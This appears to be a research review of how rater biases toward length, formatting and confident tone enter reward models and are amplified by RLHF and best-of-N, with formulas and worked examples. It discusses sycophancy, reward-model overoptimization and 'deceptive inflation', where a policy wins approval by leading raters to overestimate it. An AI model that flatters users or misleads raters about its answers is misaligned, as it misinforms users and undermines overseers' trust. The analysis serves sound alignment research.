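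| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold: +19 | Cautious, noncommittal framing: −21 |
| Reddit | Users' votes on comments | Recommendations with context, such as lists: +4 | Gives a definitive answer: +8 |

Effects of a few points may be chance, and effect sizes are only loosely comparable across datasets because the feature descriptions differ. In Community Alignment, lists beat paragraphs about 74% of the time, a preference too large to dismiss for either reason. But raters disagreed about this more than about any other feature, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

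Raters in three of the datasets tended to reject answers that expressed doubt, but the features group honest uncertainty with evasion. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets "I'm not sure what you mean" has good reason to pick the other answer. PRISM's raters, who often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, also tended to reject answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8) and answers that refused to express any opinion (−14). They seem to have wanted balanced answers with some substance.

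*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured doubt more narrowly, by looking for particular phrases. In the four datasets used to train an open reward model, hedges such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%, compared with 2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones, and emphatic answers no more often than plain ones.

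A separate experiment by the same researchers suggests why. They showed 25 people only the openings of answers to trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answers. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A plain statement sounds sure, so a chatbot can gain whatever advantage confidence brings by leaving out its doubts. The dataset figures need some caution because one of the four collections is described as synthetic, and its labels may not record raters' choices.

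Directness also had large effects, but it is often a real virtue. In Community Alignment, answers with concrete, practical suggestions gained 36 points over answers that turned the question into an ethical or philosophical critique. In HH-RLHF, giving advice gained 7 points over asking a clarifying question first. Raters would prefer immediate advice if they were in a hurry, but also if they had already given all the relevant information.

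The extracted features captured 93% of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting choices on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Raters' choices in HH-RLHF therefore depended mostly on things that these short descriptions miss. Arena visitors didn't necessarily judge by appearance alone, since the features include refusals, which had the strongest influence in that dataset at −31 points.

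### From the labels to the scores

Zhao and colleagues show how a modest leaning in the labels becomes stronger in a reward model's rankings. They trained reward models on 30,000 HH-RLHF pairs, starting from two language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B. They then counted how often the reward model scored the raters' chosen answer higher.

| Starting model | All test pairs | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
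|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When raters had chosen the shorter answer, the Gemma-based reward model agreed with them slightly less than half the time. Since raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, these figures imply that the longer answer scored higher in about 65% of pairs with Qwen and 69% with Gemma. A reward model can favor longer answers more often than raters did even when it fits the labels perfectly. If length were the only clue and longer answers won 58% of the time, the correct Bradley-Terry model would score the longer answer 0.32 higher in every pair, so it would always rank first.

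Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, and then flattened or in some cases fell slightly. In an earlier and widely reproduced result, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) plotted reward against length for 4,000 answers from a chatbot that had not yet gone through RLHF. The reward model, trained on the same Anthropic collection, tended to score longer answers higher, which the paper considered contrary to what people want. But the plot doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the model rewarded length itself or the useful content that longer answers may have contained.

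The gap between labels and scores is far larger for expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The 5.89-point difference between plain and hedged openings corresponds to raters choosing the plain one 99.7% of the time, while the 9% difference in the labels corresponds to a score difference of at most about 0.4.

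Part of the excess probably comes from the test. Raters rarely, if ever, compared fragments that stop before naming the capital, so the reward model had to extrapolate. It may also score "I think it's" poorly because the fragment doesn't name a capital. Still, the reward model's preference runs in the same direction as the labels, and a policy in training can also write answers unlike any that raters saw.

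### Matched pairs

Matched-pair tests control how answers differ in quality. Researchers can keep the content and change the style, or keep the style and introduce one error. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a one-sentence answer correctly explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second answer incorrectly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A third repeats the error and adds an empty clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the added clause raised it by 0.19.

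The researchers used 1,327 tasks in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer. Each answer appeared in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per task. A comparison is easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

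A reward model that went only by style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. One that went only by correctness would score the same on all three. Real reward models of 2024 fell in between:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
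| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 models the researchers tested, but it did worse than chance on hard comparisons, where style favored the wrong answer. Its accuracy on these was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model was less affected by style, but its accuracy was still 25 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Although it scores correctness and verbosity separately, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

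SOLAR instead leaned toward short answers. A possible reason is that the researchers score some chat models by the probability those models assign to an answer. Each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text, which favors short answers unless a second model's probabilities correct for it. Whether a model favors long or short answers can therefore depend on how researchers calculate the score, as well as on people's preferences.

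The matching is imperfect. In the chat tasks, concise right answers averaged 40 tokens and detailed plain ones 351, so the longer versions also contained more information. Someone might reasonably prefer 350 useful tokens with one mistake to a bare summary. The detailed wrong answers in chat averaged 406 tokens, longer than the detailed right ones, which puts the right answer at a slight disadvantage even when the styles are meant to match. Neither problem explains the results in mathematics, where extra length does not make a wrong solution right, and the detailed right and wrong answers averaged 500 and 504 tokens.

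Reward models have since improved on a harder test of correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one right answer against three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. On 475 factual prompts, where some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors, the Skywork model from the table above scored 69.9%. A later Skywork model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6%. In mathematics, the earlier model scored 62.8% and the later one 77.6%.

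These gains don't establish that style matters less to newer reward models. RewardBench 2 doesn't hold style fixed, so a reward model could score well because the style it prefers happened to match the correct answers. The part of the benchmark closest to a style test contains 102 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above the wrong ones, with smaller gaps among the right answers than between right and wrong ones. The newer Skywork model scored 81.2 on this measure, and the older one scored 74.1. However, color names differ from one another much less than a paragraph differs from a formatted page.

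### Where a leaning could come from

Raters can appear to reward formatting even if they never notice it. Suppose a strong model always uses lists and is right 80% of the time, while a weak model never uses them and is right half the time. Raters pick the right answer when exactly one is right and otherwise flip a coin. Only the strong model is right in 40% of pairs, and only the weak model is right in 10%. The strong model wins that 40% plus half of the remaining 50%, for a total of 65%. An audit that controlled for length but not correctness would therefore report that lists win 65% of the time. Checking which answers were right would show that formatting had no effect, because lists would win only half of the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

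The way developers collect answers therefore affects what an audit can show. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, so an apparent preference for a style may reflect a preference for the better models that happen to use it. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four candidate answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values, so the strong preference for lists in that dataset can't come from a better model that happens to use lists. It could still come from content, if the answers in prose were also the ones that offered spiritual reflections instead of practical help. To check for such overlap, the researchers put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into one regression, and 47 of the 50 remained significant. That makes it less likely that these preferences are only side effects of other features, though the regression covers only the features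 they extracted.

Some of the preference for lists looks like real taste. Raters for Community Alignment sometimes explained their choices, and one wrote that the list format helped them "better read and understand the route planned" for a bicycle trip. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model rated 60.4% of explanations as matching at least one feature that the audit had detected in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features. The preference for lists also varied with raters' age, gender and education. Rushing could still play a part, since a hurried rater could sincerely write that a list was easier to read, and people in different groups may work at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that the preference for length also reflects real taste, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

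A reward model can also learn a bad rule from reasonable choices. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, mostly because they brought it up where it was irrelevant. One prompt asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model that learned to mark down any mention of sustainability would penalize it even in an answer about insulating a house, where it is relevant. It could overextend a sensible preference for detail in the same way.

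The starting model also affects what a reward model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen and Gemma on the same pairs with the same settings, yet their accuracies differed by nine points on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer. Malik and colleagues likewise found that starting models from the same family gave reward models different abilities. These comparisons don't establish whether Gemma already favored longer answers or learned the content less well and so relied more on length.

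Changing only the labels is a more direct way to find out what they contribute. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals on Arena, where visitors usually voted for the answer that complied with a harmful or sexual request. They trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, then repeated the training after reversing the 1,000 labels that most strongly showed this preference. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%, with little change elsewhere. Most of the aversion to refusals must therefore have come from the labels.

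The same design would work for length. Researchers could discard pairs until longer answers won exactly half of the comparisons, retrain, and see whether longer answers still scored higher in matched pairs. If they did, the remaining preference for length would have to come from the starting model or from content that tends to accompany length. The experiment could not distinguish rushed raters from raters who like detail, because both would have produced the same labels. Telling them apart requires information about the raters, and the regressions by Movva and colleagues have no term for time or pay.

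### Recruited raters and volunteers

Superficial leanings also appear among people who vote without short timers or low pay, so those conditions can't be the only source. Visitors to Chatbot Arena chose against cautious framing (−21) at least as strongly as recruited raters chose against uncertainty in HH-RLHF (−14) and PRISM (−10), and they favored headings and lists. They had no pay to lose by taking longer, but nobody paid them to check anything either, so they may have read as quickly as any crowdworker. They also wrote their own prompts, so they sometimes knew what a right answer would look like.

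Volunteers and recruited raters differ most in what they expect a chatbot to be like. Arena visitors and Reddit users favored jokes, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM chose against them. Reddit users preferred critical answers that stressed harmful consequences, but Community Alignment raters did not. The people, prompts and answers all differed between datasets, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pay.

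Liu, Yao and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because they tested reward models trained from the same starting model on 60,000 pairs from each source. Average accuracy on RM-Bench was 60.1% with HH-RLHF labels, 56.9% with votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and 52.2% with Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. HH-RLHF's recruited raters gave the best result, even though Stack Exchange voters can take days to try out an answer. But HH-RLHF includes judgments about harm, and safety is one of the benchmark's four domains, which could account for much of its lead. The averages combine easy, normal and hard comparisons, so they don't show which labels produced the strongest preference for style.

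MultiPref would allow a better comparison because graduates and crowdworkers judged the same pairs, but it was not among the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues audited. If the crowdworkers favored lists and length more than the graduates did, the difference could not come from the models that wrote the answers or from the reward model's pretraining.

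## How optimization enlarges a small bias in the labels

If 60% of raters prefer a confident answer to an equally good hedged one, a chatbot trained on their choices may give the confident answer 88% or even 98% of the time. This can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Shapira and colleagues derive the effect from the training goal of earning a high reward without moving far from the starting policy.

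### The reweighting formula

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the answer's reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's answers y, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. A larger β means stronger optimization pressure and a weaker penalty on this divergence.

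At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires r(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. An answer that the starting policy never writes stays at zero, so in this ideal case training can spread a habit but can't create one.

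To see what happens to a feature such as a confident tone, let g(y) be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Its share after training is the starting policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original share leaves

change in share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance over the starting policy's answers is positive when answers with the feature have above-average weights. A feature, whether flattery or correctness, becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

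When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the rule becomes simpler:

change in share ≈ β × Cov(g, r) = β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the feature, and the reward gap is the average reward of those answers minus that of the others. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do.

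The formula describes ideal training, but *CriticHack* (2026) found that the same kind of reweighting predicted real training results for robots. The researchers reweighted a robot policy's attempts from before training by reward, then compared the predicted changes with those that training produced. Across 26 settings, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for errors in which the robot handled the wrong object, and 0.79 for successes. In one cube-stacking task, the reward model scored stacks higher when the cube came from a particular position, so the formula predicted more wrong-cube errors only when the wrong cube was in that position. Some predictions used the reward gain that training had reached, so they don't show that the formula can predict how far training will go. Shapira and colleagues' own experiments on language models also support the predicted direction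 of change.

### A 60% preference under pressure

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the starting policy's answers are confident and that confident answers beat equally good hedged ones 60% of the time. The reward gap between the two is then 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 1.5 for each unit of β.

| Optimization pressure (β) | Share of confident answers |
|---|---|
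| 0 (before training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The simpler rule for small β predicts a rise of about 10 points per unit of β. The prediction is nearly exact at β = 1, but at β = 5 it gives an impossible 101%.

These pressures are within the range that researchers have used. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with penalties corresponding to β = 1, 2 and 10. Values of β from different projects are hard to compare, though, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

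Xiao and colleagues show that at β = 1 the trained policy's answers match the raters' split exactly only if the starting policy's answers are evenly split. When 60% of raters prefer confident answers, training raises the share of confident answers from 10% to 14%, or from 90% to 93%, depending on where the policy starts. Without any penalty, even a 51% preference for confidence makes every answer confident, because the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer.

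A chatbot that is confident 98% of the time is therefore weak evidence that raters strongly prefer confidence, because training may have enlarged a mild preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same reasoning to their example of a shift from 50% to 53%. At β = 10, the resulting lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a feature that started in half of the answers ends up in 77%.

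Optimization adds fewer confident answers when the starting policy rarely gives them. At β = 5, with the same 60% preference, a policy that gave confident answers 10% of the time would rise to 46%, but one that began at 1% would reach only 7%. Shapira and colleagues make this point about agreement with a false belief. If the starting policy almost always gives the correct answer whatever the user believes, training has few agreeing answers to reward. Stronger optimization can still overcome a low starting rate, and at β = 20 the policy that began at 1% would reach 97%.

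### Confidence against correctness

Raters usually care about correctness as well as tone. Suppose hurried raters choose the confident answer 65% of the time when two answers are equally correct, and the correct answer 55% of the time when both are equally confident. Confidence is then worth 0.62 points of reward and correctness 0.20. Suppose too that the points add up, so a confident tone can make up for an error.

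On a hard question, the starting policy might not know enough to give an answer that is both confident and correct. If half of its answers are confident and wrong, half are hedged and correct, and the wrong answers score 0.42 higher, then about 89% of the trained policy's answers are wrong at β = 5. Raters did prefer correct answers, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

If checking raises the preference for correct answers to 80% and lowers the preference for confident ones to 55%, the points become 1.39 for correctness and 0.20 for confidence. The wrong answers then score 1.19 lower than the correct ones, and at β = 5 under 1% of the answers are wrong. Optimization increases the share of wrong answers whenever the preference for confidence is stronger than the preference for correctness. If raters choose confident answers 60% of the time and correct ones 58%, the share of wrong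 answers rises to 60% at β = 5 and 70% at β = 10.

Rating workforces probably include both hurried and careful raters. When comparing the two answers to the hard question, the assumed hurried raters pick the wrong one 60% of the time and the careful raters 23%. If half of the raters are hurried, the wrong answer wins 42% of comparisons, and training at β = 5 cuts its share of the policy's answers to 16%. Training increases that share only if more than about 72% of raters are hurried, and if 90% are, the share reaches 79%. On these assumptions, a minority of hurried raters would not make the policy wrong more often than it was before training, but it would leave many more errors than careful raters alone would.

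The outcome also depends on which answers the starting policy writes. In the table, only the mix of starting answers changes. Every row has the same hurried raters' preferences, β = 5, and half of the starting answers correct.

| Confident, correct | Confident, wrong | Hedged, correct | Hedged, wrong | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 44% |
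| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 90% |

In the last row, the starting policy mostly sounds confident when it is right, so rewarding confidence also rewards correctness. The same labels can therefore make a chatbot more accurate on familiar subjects and less accurate on hard ones, and an average over all questions could hide the loss.

Careful labels help only if the reward model can recognize a correct answer to a new question. In the RM-Bench tests, reward models from 2024 often gave similar scores to right and wrong math solutions. Suppose a reward model learns from the careful raters but detects only tone on an unfamiliar question. Correctness then doesn't raise the score, and the raters' small remaining preference for confidence makes 73% of the answers wrong at β = 5.

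*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reaches a related result for raters who see only part of what a policy did. If training finds a policy that is best according to what raters see but not best in fact, that policy must show at least one of two faults compared with a policy that really is best. One is "deceptive inflation", where the policy earns more approval by leading raters to overestimate it. The other is "overjustification", where the policy spends an undesirable amount of effort justifying itself to them. A rater who skips the end of an answer, as many did in the mouse-tracking study, also sees only part of it, although she could have read the rest.

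### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N has a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than y. Best-of-N keeps y if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This describes the actual procedure rather than an ideal version of it, provided that two answers never tie for the top score.

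Best-of-N sampling picks the answer with the highest score, regardless of how large its lead is. If every confident answer scores above every hedged one, it returns a hedged answer only when all N draws are hedged. If the model's answers are half confident and half hedged, the share of confident answers returned is 94% with four draws and over 99% with eight. Under the same ranking, these shares would not change if raters preferred confidence only 51% of the time. In practice, the effect is weaker because answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so some hedged answers outrank confident ones.

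Researchers often compare best-of-N with training by how far each moves the policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The usual formula for best-of-N is ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for four draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true KL divergence can be very different. For example, if the policy can write only one confident and one hedged answer, the KL divergence for four draws is 0.46.

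### Rare answers that reverse the direction

At low optimization pressure, the average reward gap decides whether a feature spreads, but as β grows, the exponential weight gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the starting answers correct a user's false belief and half agree with it. Every correction scores 1. Agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 3, perhaps because it is unusually warm and well written. Corrections score much higher on average, and at β = 1 training cuts agreement from 50% to 30%. At β = 3 the rare high-scoring answers carry most of the weight, and agreement rises to 80%. The reversal can also make corrections more common, if the rare high-scoring answers are excellent corrections.

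The effect of best-of-N can likewise reverse as N grows. Suppose half of the starting answers are confident, and confident answers make up 60% of the top-scoring half but only 30% of the top 1%. If the mix is even within the top 1%, the rest of the top half, and the bottom half, best-of-4 raises the confident share among selected answers to 58%, while best-of-500 lowers it to 30%. A test with a few draws can therefore mispredict the direction of the effect under heavier optimization.

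*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it was. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a mistaken score of 1,000. A policy that gives that answer one time in 1,000 gains 0.9 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0014. By comparison, in the example with the 60% preference, training at β = 5 gained less than 0.2 points with a KL divergence of 0.33.

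Their tests on open reward models found little sign of such errors. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. The highest-scoring string they found in a search scored only about 1.9 points above the average answer. It was so improbable that using it even 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13. They tested only two small or medium reward models, neither recent, and they warn that future rewards may behave differently. The problem can't occur when the reward has an upper limit, as with Microsoft AI's reward, which is a probability and can't exceed 1.

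A modest preference for length or confidence can spread even without extreme errors, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, but they say that independence probably fails in practice. It fails in the hard-question example, where the reward model overrates the wrong answers specifically.

### Which comparisons create the gap

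Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the labels. Take a prompt that implies a false belief. A mixed pair consists of an answer y₁ that agrees with the belief and an answer y₀ that corrects it, both drawn from the starting policy. If P(y₁ beats y₀) is the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln( P(y₁ beats y₀) / P(y₀ beats y₁) )

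B is the average score lead that agreeing answers would need over correcting answers for the Bradley-Terry formula to explain raters' choices between them. If the formula can fit those choices exactly, B equals the reward gap. In that case, low optimization pressure increases agreement with the false belief when B is positive and reduces it when B is negative.

B can be negative even if agreeing answers win most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are flattery so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the crude ones have such a large deficit that B is −0.09.

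Under the training formula, a policy can become more sycophantic even when B is negative, so an auditor who measures only the average reward gap can predict the wrong direction. If half of the starting answers agree with the user, agreement falls only when β is very small. It rises to 57% at β = 1 and to 87% at β = 5. Training quickly removes the crude flattery, so its low score no longer matters, and the milder kind becomes dominant.

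When the Bradley-Terry formula can't fit the choices, B and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also prove that such a reversal requires a sizeable misfit. For example, if all the real and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, the gap must be positive whenever B exceeds 0.22, or a preference of about 56%.

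B can be positive even if raters favor neither side of an issue. They may prefer an answer that opposes a policy when the user opposes it and one that supports the policy when the user supports it. Collecting prompts from users on both sides therefore wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model could learn from both to reward agreement with the user.

### Raters who write their own prompts

Raters might favor an answer that agrees with the user because they find it kinder or more tactful, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and think the answer is correct.

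If the second reason is important, it matters whether raters wrote the prompts they judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when they did, because a person whose question contains a mistake is likely to believe it. Suppose that 90% of people who hold a misconception pick the answer that endorses it, and 30% of other people do. If a fifth of independent raters hold the misconception, the endorsing answer wins 42% of their comparisons, and training makes it rarer. If the raters wrote the misconception into their own prompts and all believe it, the endorsing answer wins 90%, and training makes it more common.

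The paper doesn't test the conjecture. A developer could do so by giving the same pairs to the prompts' writers and to independent raters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts, so their votes would be a natural source of data. Writers may also have an advantage in judging answers, since a person who asks about her own code can run it and see which answer works. The conjecture is most plausible for beliefs that the writer can't quickly check.

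Haste could affect both kinds of rater. Judging an answer by what one already believes is quick, so a hurried independent rater who shares the prompt writer's misconception is likely to judge the answer much as the writer would. More time would help her only if she doubted the belief enough to check it.

### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted reward function, and training that finds the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues say that real systems only approximate these conditions, and that limited reward models and reward hacking could change the predicted effects. Developers also often stop training early. Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the optimum itself is distorted.

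These assumptions weaken Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modeling. Their analysis of the labels assumes a reward model with no failures of its own, so it couldn't have identified such failures as a cause. Part of the reward gap in a real reward model may come from the language model it started from, as Zhao and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Gemma suggests.

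The derivation also treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to one question without affecting the others, but a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns to sound confident on questions where its answers varied, it may also sound more confident on questions where it was reliably cautious. Consistent answers to a prompt would then protect the policy less than the formula implies.

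## Training experiments on length, formatting and confident tone

According to the reweighting formula, training should spread whatever features the reward model favors. Experiments that compare a policy's answers before and after training test how preference labels affect the reward model and how the reward model affects the policy. They use existing or model-generated labels and don't vary raters' time or pay, so they can't show whether rushing biased the labels.

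### How much of the gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023, on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, pairs of technical answers were ranked by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies, some under instructions to be unhelpful, and the labels came from the instructions rather than from raters.

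Longer answers tend to get higher rewards, so reward can rise during training just because answers get longer. To separate this effect from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. They compared average rewards within each band, then divided the combined gain within bands by the total gain. If training had only moved answers into longer bands, this ratio would be zero.

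| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain left with length fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |

On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised this within-length share of the gain to 15%, but mostly because the total gain shrank to 0.20. The gain on Stack depended least on length under either penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers require other qualities, but also that Stack's answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

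The share of labels favoring longer answers doesn't predict these results. WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet its policy gained almost nothing except length. RLCD's answers became more than 50% longer without any human raters, so rushed rating isn't necessary for training to make answers longer.

The band method counts everything that comes with extra length as length, including useful content. In the paper's opening example, an answer grows from 59 to 243 tokens. In other sample answers, the quality of the additions is mixed. Before training, the WebGPT policy explained in one sentence that muscle memory keeps adults from rolling out of bed. After training, it wrote seven sentences that covered safety, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the policy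 chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but added a long and partly confused explanation.

Singhal and colleagues trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF with a learned reward model. They measured improvement with a panel of simulated raters built from OpenAI models, which had preferred ordinary RLHF answers to answers from before that training 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD. Longer answers may have been better, or the simulated raters may also have favored longer answers. People did not judge the answers, and the researchers did not check whether they were correct.

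### Why reward models learned length

Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward models predicted each preference label during training. For most pairs, the predicted gap between the two answers stayed near zero, so the models had learned little that could distinguish the answers. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, as did most of the confident mistakes. This tendency was strongest on WebGPT. A reward model that can't learn what makes an answer good may therefore rely on a weak pattern that is easy to learn.

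On Stack, removing pairs until the labels no longer favored length led to a policy whose answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. The simulated raters preferred these answers to those of the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, reward still rose strongly with length after the same balancing, so the imbalance in the labels was not the only cause of that correlation.

Some of the growth in answer length may come from the training algorithm. *CAPE* (2025) cites work by Fatemi and colleagues on PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Singhal and colleagues used. When an answer earns a negative reward, PPO spreads the penalty over its tokens, so a longer answer loses less per token. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to favor shorter answers, length did not increase. In that case the reward mattered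 more than any bias toward length in the algorithm.

Training still makes answers longer in newer systems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. The model's answers on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a length-aware version of GRPO, they stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Much of the improvement evidently didn't depend on longer answers, although an AI judge grades that benchmark as well.

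### When the learned reward rises and the true one falls

As a policy is optimized more strongly against a learned reward model, its reward can keep rising while its answers get worse by the raters' own standards. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every policy would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its scores counted as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against them, and scored the resulting policies with the 6-billion-parameter model.

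The true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the learned reward went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies. The true reward, measured from the starting policy, followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization erodes it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Both coefficients depend on the setup. For illustration, take best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true reward peaks at 1.0 when N is about 147. By N = 60,000 it has fallen to 0.66, about the same as with N = 4.

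Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also fit data up to N = 60,000. Their reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. In these runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't increase the true reward reached at a given KL distance from the initial policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

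Rater error can't explain the decline in true reward, since every label agreed with the true reward. Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimization, which suggests that the decline comes from what the reward models failed to learn. Independent random error in their scores can't explain it either. If the learned reward were the true reward plus normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would rise by half of any gain in learned reward and would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that another kind of error must cause the decline.

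In actual RLHF, people replace the 6-billion-parameter model, so the peak is where their approval starts to fall. Correctness can start falling earlier, because a policy can gain approval while becoming less accurate if hurried raters approve long wrong answers. Stopping at the peak would not prevent this.

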